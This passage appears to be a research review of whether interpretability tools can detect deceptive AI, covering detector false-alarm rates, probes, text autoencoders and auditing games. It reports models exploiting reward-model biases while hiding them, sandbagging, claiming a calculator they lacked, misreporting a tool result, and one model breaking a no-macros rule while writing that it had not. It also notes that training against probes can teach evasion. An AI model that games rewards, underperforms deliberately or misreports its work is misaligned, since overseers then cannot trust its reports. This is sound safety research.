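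Even a complete list of accurately labelled features might not show which models deceive, because the danger may lie in how a model combines them. For example, features for what is true and what the user believes are harmless on their own, but a model could use them together to deceive. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* compares features to atoms, whose individual properties are a poor guide to whether a substance is dangerous. A feature that responds to guns could belong to a model that plans violence or to one that recognises weapons in photographs.

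The essay adds that a model's dangerous properties are usually broad abilities, such as awareness of its own situation. That awareness may consist of knowing the date, the place and what the user needs, which a good assistant also has to know. Part of the explanation for a model's behavior may also lie outside the network. If an agent follows a recipe book, the network's weights explain how it reads and obeys instructions, but not what it will cook.

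Circuit finding partly addresses this because it studies connections as well as parts. An attribution graph could show that a feature for "the user won't check this" increased the probability of a false report. Another commenter on Nanda's essay suggests looking for concepts that don't belong in the task, such as advanced bioengineering during a request for a cake recipe. This might catch crude cases, but it would be less useful for the coding agent, because thinking about what the user will check is a normal part of writing a good report.

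Training can also change how a model represents things, so a detector that works on one version needs testing again on the next.

### Most alarms would be false

Suppose researchers overcame all this and built a detector that catches 99% of deceptive cases and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. They run it on a million cases, of which 100 are deceptive. It catches 99 of them, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 honest cases, or 9,999. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, about one in a hundred.

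In general, if *p* is the share of cases that are deceptive, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Catching the last deceptive case would hardly change the result. The false-alarm rate matters much more:

| False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
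| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 99 | 10 | 91% |

The number of false alarms also depends on the unit of text the detector checks. A detector that checked every token separately, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, would raise about 100 false alarms on an honest agent that wrote 10,000 tokens.

A second check can remove most false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the detector and its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, 98 real alarms and 100 false ones will remain. But the mistakes may well be related. If the detector flags fiction as lying, an AI system that checks the flagged transcripts might do the same.

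Anthropic used a similar two-stage method to look for another kind of rare event, cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The scan found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious, or one for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts.

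The scan shows that AI reviewers make a huge number of alarms manageable. But a web address is much easier to recognize than an intention to deceive. Also, no detector can find anything in cases it isn't given, and a smaller scan had missed one of the four incidents because it overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access.

### Nanda's argument and the 99.9% proposal

Nanda once believed that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In May 2025, shortly after Amodei's essay, he explained in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* why he had changed his mind. He accepts that a deceptive model would probably find it harder to fake its internal activity than its answers. But he thinks people who conclude that only interpretability can work see the deep flaws in behavioural tests and assume that interpretability has none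 as serious.

His reasons include errors in the tools, the lack of a known right answer to check explanations against, and the difficulty of proving a negative. He also expects models to contain a long tail of crude rules and half-learned behaviours alongside their cleaner mechanisms. He guesses that deception is among the cleaner mechanisms, but he isn't sure.

Nanda doubts that any current approach, including behavioural tests, can provide very reliable protection against systems far more intelligent than people, perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He makes a large exception for research done by great numbers of AI systems, because he doesn't feel able to predict what they might achieve. That possibility is less remote than when he wrote, since AI agents already run experiments on neurons.

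In the discussion below the essay, a commenter proposed a way to avoid having to prove that a model has no deceptive circuits. If researchers understood 99.9% of the model, they could run only that part, so any deceptive circuit in the remaining 0.1% would never operate. The understood part might still be capable enough to do research, or to oversee other systems while people worked on the rest.

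This proposal is clever because it makes the unexplained part irrelevant, so nobody has to search it. Another commenter agreed in principle but replied that existing explanations account for only about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model that researchers try to explain. The replacement for Anthropic's 18-layer model supports this doubt, since its next token often differed from the original's.

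Nanda answered that researchers use "understand" too loosely. A reconstruction made of labelled features can carry a lot of information that the labels don't cover. For example, a feature labelled "polite tone" might have an activity of 3.1 on one prompt and 3.2 on another, and later parts of the model could use the difference for something else. The label might also be slightly wrong. In either case, running only the labelled features would still include unexplained computation.

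He said he might agree under a stricter definition of understanding. Even then, he would worry about what could emerge from many rules that each make sense separately, and he put the chance that a superintelligence could smuggle something harmful into such a system at more than 0.1%. But he worried most about whether anyone could reach 99.9%. If they could, he thought the proposal might plausibly help.

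### What an unreliable detector is good for

A detector can still be useful even if 99 out of 100 of its alarms are false. In the example above, it narrows a million cases to about 10,000, which include 99 of the 100 deceptive ones. An alarm is therefore a good reason to read a transcript, though not to withdraw a model.

Nanda recommends using interpretability as one layer among several. A probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's internal activity, takes very little compute to run and can screen for cases that need a more demanding check. Even if it is less accurate than the other layers, it helps as long as it makes different mistakes. Inspecting a model's internals can also suggest explanations for strange behaviour, which researchers then test by other means. Wiblin summarises Nanda's hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time. Taken literally,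 that would miss about a fifth of the concepts at any moment, which is far from a guarantee but could still give an investigator a great deal to work with.

Some critics would still put the effort elsewhere. A commenter who works on controlling untrusted models argued that developers may need to convince other people that a model is deceptive, as well as detect the deception themselves, and was somewhat sceptical that evidence from inside the model would convince them. Smith and colleagues likewise say that a detector needs a demonstrated track record before anyone relies on it for a decision as serious as pausing a deployment.

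Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 show both the value and the limits of such evidence. In its audits, an investigator used interpretability tools to check each transcript for signs that the model privately treated the situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the internal evidence connected this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three other recent Claude models. Someone who read only the model's outputs could have missed many of these cases. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

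## What has been found in models that hide something

Confirmed cases of natural deception are scarce, so researchers often test their tools on models in which they have planted a secret themselves. They call these "model organisms", after the animals biologists breed for laboratory work. In these experiments, how much the investigators knew in advance matters as much as which tool they used.

### A model trained to please its reward model

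Companies often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that imitates human judgements and scores the first one's answers. Reward models make systematic mistakes, which a language model could exploit if it knew about them. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a model that researchers trained to do this. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models' biases, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them.

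The model also began to act on biases it had only read about, such as reward models' supposed preference for poems followed by an extra verse about the poem itself. This suggests that the model had learned a general goal of pleasing reward models, not just a list of habits.

Lindsey and colleagues drew attribution graphs for this model, whose goal they already knew. They trained a replacement with 10 million features on ordinary text and the invented documents, but not on any conversations. In that text, one feature was active almost only in passages about the biases. They then tested 100 short questions and statements, with and without formatting them as a conversation between a human and an assistant. The feature was active on all 100 with the formatting, but on only one, a request for a poem, without it.

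The graphs linked this feature and several related ones to particular answers. In one example, the user asked for a one-line poem and the model added a verse about its own poem. The conversation format activated the bias features, which, together with poetry features, activated features for adding something to a finished text. The table shows what happened when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the bias features.

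| Behaviour | Trained directly? | Normal rate | Rate with bias features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem | No | 48% | 12% |
| Advising a call to 911 after a question about law schools | No | 42% | 6% |
| Advising the user to vote after the same question | Yes | 56% | 0% |

In a fourth example, the user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, and the model answered "Chocolate". Unlike in the other examples, most of the support for this answer came from features for herbs and recipes that led directly to the word. Training had apparently given the model a habit of suggesting chocolate that did not depend on thinking about reward models. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so the model's goal also contributed.

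Researchers could tell from a single feature, without finding a circuit, that the model associates every conversation with reward models' biases. But the feature was active in every conversation, so a monitor that read it couldn't have identified the biased answers. Researchers needed the graphs to see which answers depended on the feature.

The researchers knew what subject to look for, and their replacement model had learned its features from text that included documents describing the biases. Someone investigating a fault that arose naturally would have neither advantage.

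### Investigators who didn't know the secret

Before this, Anthropic had used the same model in an auditing game. Four teams investigated it without knowing its goal or how it had been trained. Three teams could examine the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the goal. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not discover the goal.

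None of the successful methods requires tracing a circuit. The game is good evidence that people can uncover a secret they weren't told about, but weaker evidence of how much looking inside the model helped. The training data contained documents that spelled out the biases, so a team that found one suspicious feature could search for the passages that activated it and read the explanation there. One team without access to the model's internals or the training data failed, but that single failure can't show which kind of access mattered.

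A replication on Llama, Meta's open model, leaves this unsettled. Anthropic reports that simple methods based only on the model's outputs failed to uncover the goal. A sparse autoencoder feature related to reinforcement learning was active when the model exploited the biases. But the researchers didn't run another game, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped anyone find the goal.

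In later work, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, had AI agents investigate the original model. Agents with a tool that translates internal activity into text found the cause of the misbehaviour more effectively than agents with other tools. Some succeeded even though neither they nor the tool had been exposed to the training data that caused it.

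Sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability, has been harder to detect. In a game designed to test detection, neither methods based on outputs nor simple methods that examine a model's internals could consistently tell sandbagging models from weak ones. Further training restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it also improved some honest models, which could then be mistaken for sandbaggers.

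### Written reasoning that hides the real steps

A model can also hide something without being trained to. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. The model wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, so the model was probably guessing.

In a second version, the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and to have got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4. According to the graph, the model got 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5, but its written reasoning presented the number as a step towards the answer. The true cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, which is close enough to 0.8 that a reader making a rough check might not have noticed the error.

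For comparison, the researchers used a problem the model could solve, the square root of 0.64. The graph showed the model finding the square root of 64, which matched the steps it wrote out. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning on the cosine problem changed to match, but on the square root it still reached the right answer every time, sometimes after reconsidering.

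Changing the hint, a purely behavioural test, is enough to show that the cosine answer depends on it. The attribution graph also showed how the hint led to the answer, and suppressing the features for 4, for 5 and for dividing by 5 confirmed this by moving the answer away from 0.8. The graph didn't show why the model used the hint, because attribution graphs treat attention as fixed. It also couldn't rule out a hidden calculation in the version without a hint. The researchers chose these problems with a clear guess about what they would find, which made the search much easier than a real audit.

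### Withheld answers

Models sometimes give a wrong answer when the user announces a harmful purpose. Smith and colleagues doubted that this was always deception. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, examined what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku in these cases. Although nobody had planted the behaviour, the researchers knew the right answers and could trigger it by adding a sentence to the prompt.

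They wrote 129 questions with two possible answers each, and the model got all of them right. When a statement of harmful intent came before each question, the model got 62 right (48.1%), about what guessing would give. A model that reliably identified the right answer and chose the other one would score close to zero.

Goel and colleagues considered three explanations:

- The harmful context might change what the model takes to be true. They tested this with a feature that is normally active on correct answers. It was weaker than usual, but it was still more active on the correct answer in 93% of cases.
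- The model might select the correct answer as usual and reverse it at the last moment. In that case, the attention heads that select answers would still favour the correct one, but they often didn't.
- Something might prevent those heads from attending to the correct answer. The evidence supported this explanation.

They used QK attributions to find what interfered. These heads normally attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, as on the World War II question. With harmful intent, a refusal feature on the query side also combined with harm-detection features on the key side and lowered the attention score. This effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The two influences left the right and wrong answers with similar scores, and the wrong one often scored slightly higher.

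In other contexts, the refusal feature is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Suppressing it raised accuracy to 93%, and suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer attention heads had the same effect. These results are strong evidence that the feature causes most of the withholding.

A simple readout showed that the model usually still represented the right answer, but the circuit was needed to find where that answer got lost. The circuit also makes it less likely that the model was choosing to lie, which someone who saw only the readout might have concluded. The refusal feature lowers attention to harmful phrases and has almost no direct effect on features for correct answers.

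The account is incomplete. Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the correct answer didn't reliably restore accuracy, though adding it to the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%. Unexplained errors in the feature decomposition also interacted with the refusal feature. Before it was trained as an assistant, the model answered every question correctly, whether or not the intent was harmful, but Goel and colleagues don't know whether later training created the mechanism or repurposed an existing one.

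### Neurons that changed during finetuning

Investigators who have a copy of a model from before it acquired a fault can look for what changed. Shone and Dunlap compared every neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. They tested models with three kinds of planted behaviour: backdoors, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model misbehave more widely. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the trait never appears in them.

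Shone and Dunlap found that finetuning reuses functions the neurons already had, so descriptions of the original neurons stay useful to an investigator. Their methods helped an auditor find hidden behaviours from the weights, without waiting for a prompt to trigger them. An auditor can do this with a list of the neurons that changed, even if no one has traced a circuit between them.

They also examined models that had supposedly unlearned dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The methods whose effects carried over to new questions seemed to work like a backdoor, in that certain inputs switched on a mechanism that lowered the model's accuracy. A low score on a test of hazardous knowledge is therefore poor evidence that the knowledge is gone.

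Neurons did less well as detectors. They generally recognised harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. But they need no labels, which matters most for faults that nobody has collected examples of.

### Probes

Probes are the simplest of the trained classifiers. If *h* is a model's activity at one layer, a linear probe computes

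score = *w*ᵀ*h* + *b*

and raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the score separates labelled examples of two kinds. A probe doesn't show how the model produced its activity or whether the model uses the property being read.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested probes for deception in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). It trained them on simple examples, such as a model following instructions to be honest or dishonest, then tested them on more realistic cases in which Llama-3.3-70B hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. When set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. Apollo Research considered this promising but not enough for a robust defence. A false-alarm rate of 1% is also far too high if deception is rare.

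In 2025, the Google DeepMind team that later published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* compared probes with sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Ordinary linear probes did better than classifiers built on autoencoder features. The autoencoder had split the model's activity into understandable pieces but discarded information that the probe could use. However, the researchers could label harmful intent in advance, which the teams in the auditing game couldn't do with the property they were looking for.

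Probes have also got furthest in practice with harmful requests. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) describes a production system in which a probe reads all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a second stage, which combines the probe with a finetuned Claude Haiku 4.5 classifier. The probe averages its scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd token can't set it off. Removing either this averaging or a training feature that emphasises the most confident predictions roughly tripled the success rate of attacks.

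The combined stage let fewer attacks through than either classifier alone because the two made partly different mistakes. The system refused 0.05% of production traffic, down from 0.38%. An internal readout that takes little compute can therefore screen traffic at full scale, but its designers could collect plenty of clear examples of harmful requests, which nobody can yet do for strategic deception.

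Developers might also be tempted to train a model until the probe stops flagging its answers. This can make the model more honest or teach it to evade the probe. Honesty is more likely if the probe misses few lies and the training keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

### Translating activity into text

A probe answers one question that someone chose in advance. Natural language autoencoders, the tool that helped the auditing agents, produce a description of whatever the activity seems to contain. One language model, the verbaliser, turns a vector of activity *h* into a text *z*. A second model, the reconstructor, tries to recover *h* from the text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both to minimise the average of

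‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

where *R* is the reconstructor. A text that leaves out important information should make the reconstruction worse, so the training rewards informative descriptions without anyone having to label what *h* means. Both models start as copies of the model under study and first practise on summaries of ordinary text. Without this practice, the verbaliser writes nonsense.

The finished versions reproduced 60 to 80% of the variance in the activity. The rest is missing from the descriptions, and the score doesn't show whether the missing part matters. Paraphrasing the text, reordering it or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words rather than in a private code that the two models might have invented.

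The descriptions contain many false statements. For instance, when given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a particular source that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. Researchers can check claims about the prompt by reading it, but they can't check claims about the model's beliefs that way.

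Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions change sensibly when the transcripts change. They counted Claude Opus 4.6 as aware of being tested if the description of any of 50 randomly chosen tokens in a transcript indicated that awareness. Awareness was more common in test transcripts than in real use, and it fell when they made the tests more realistic, even in transcripts where the model had written almost nothing about being tested. Checking 50 tokens gives the method many chances to produce a false positive, but it flagged only 2 of 50 real coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

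A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, gives single words instead of sentences. It measures how small changes to the activity at a middle layer affect what comes later, and averages this over many positions to get one fixed translation from activity to words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activity and mostly discarding the groups that gave noisy results. The new version better revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. It is still a single linear map at each layer, so it takes much less compute to run than a language model that writes a description.

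Lindsey reports that tools for translating activity into text now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The company does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which fits the evidence. A monitor can still be useful if it invents some details, as long as a person or another tool checks its alarms, but a model's developers couldn't safely be reassured by the absence of an alarm.

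### Raising an alarm and explaining it

An incident in the safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how a readout and a circuit can be used together. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model falsely reported that the tool had returned 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

The text descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, not before it. On its own, that mention could have looked like proof of a lie. The descriptions also suggested that the model had calculated 491 before calling the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then drew an attribution graph, which showed features for a number ending in 91 on the original problem. When the model answered, it attended to both its own result and the tool's, but more strongly to its own. The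 researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy without planning to deceive anyone.

The graph was useful because there was a specific disagreement to settle and only one token to explain. It identified a cause for the number 491, but it couldn't establish why the model didn't mention the tool, and that omission is what might have been deceptive.

This suggests using probes and text tools, which are easy enough to apply widely, to find suspicious moments, and then using circuits to help explain them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that the outputs of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves", because an expert still has to interpret them. That work is reasonable for a few serious incidents but not for every conversation.

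Researchers can also explain an alarm without finding a circuit. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The text descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, and they could then repair the data.

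In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) work at a level between the two. Their earlier method at OpenAI first picked out the features whose activity changed most after a bad finetuning. Attribution instead estimates which features contributed to a particular bad answer. This gives a list of likely causes without tracing how they affect one another. Such a list may be enough for many repairs, and it avoids some of the errors that build up along a traced path.

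The main weakness of the division of labour is that nobody will draw a graph for a conversation unless a readout flags it. Better circuits would then give better explanations of the deceptions that monitors catch, but would not help detect more deceptions.

### Planted faults and natural ones

Planting a fault in a model gives researchers a known answer to check against, but it can also make the fault too easy to find. Narrow finetuning often causes a detectable change in a model's activity, even when the model is processing text unrelated to the training subject. When researchers translated this change into words for a small Gemma model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the top word was "Culinary". A tool that finds a fault this way may be detecting the recent training rather than the fault.

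Natural faults come from the same long training as everything else the model does. There may be no earlier version of the model that is identical except for the fault, and no document in the training data that describes the fault. Comparing neurons before and after finetuning would still help if a developer knew roughly when a fault appeared, but it would also show thousands of harmless changes.

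Some of the behaviour in these experiments did arise naturally. During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, the model had instructions not to use macros, which automate commands. It used one anyway and added a line to its program declaring that it hadn't. The text descriptions portrayed this as a trick to mislead whatever was grading the work, although the model's written output didn't mention any such aim. This is closer to strategic deception than anything in the soup example, but nobody knows for certain what the model intended, so the case can't show how often the tool is right.

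Success on a planted fault shows that a method can work when the signal is strong and someone has an idea of what to look for. It doesn't show how often the method would detect natural faults. Lindsey and colleagues think there is a very significant chance that their own method would miss the computation that matters for safety.
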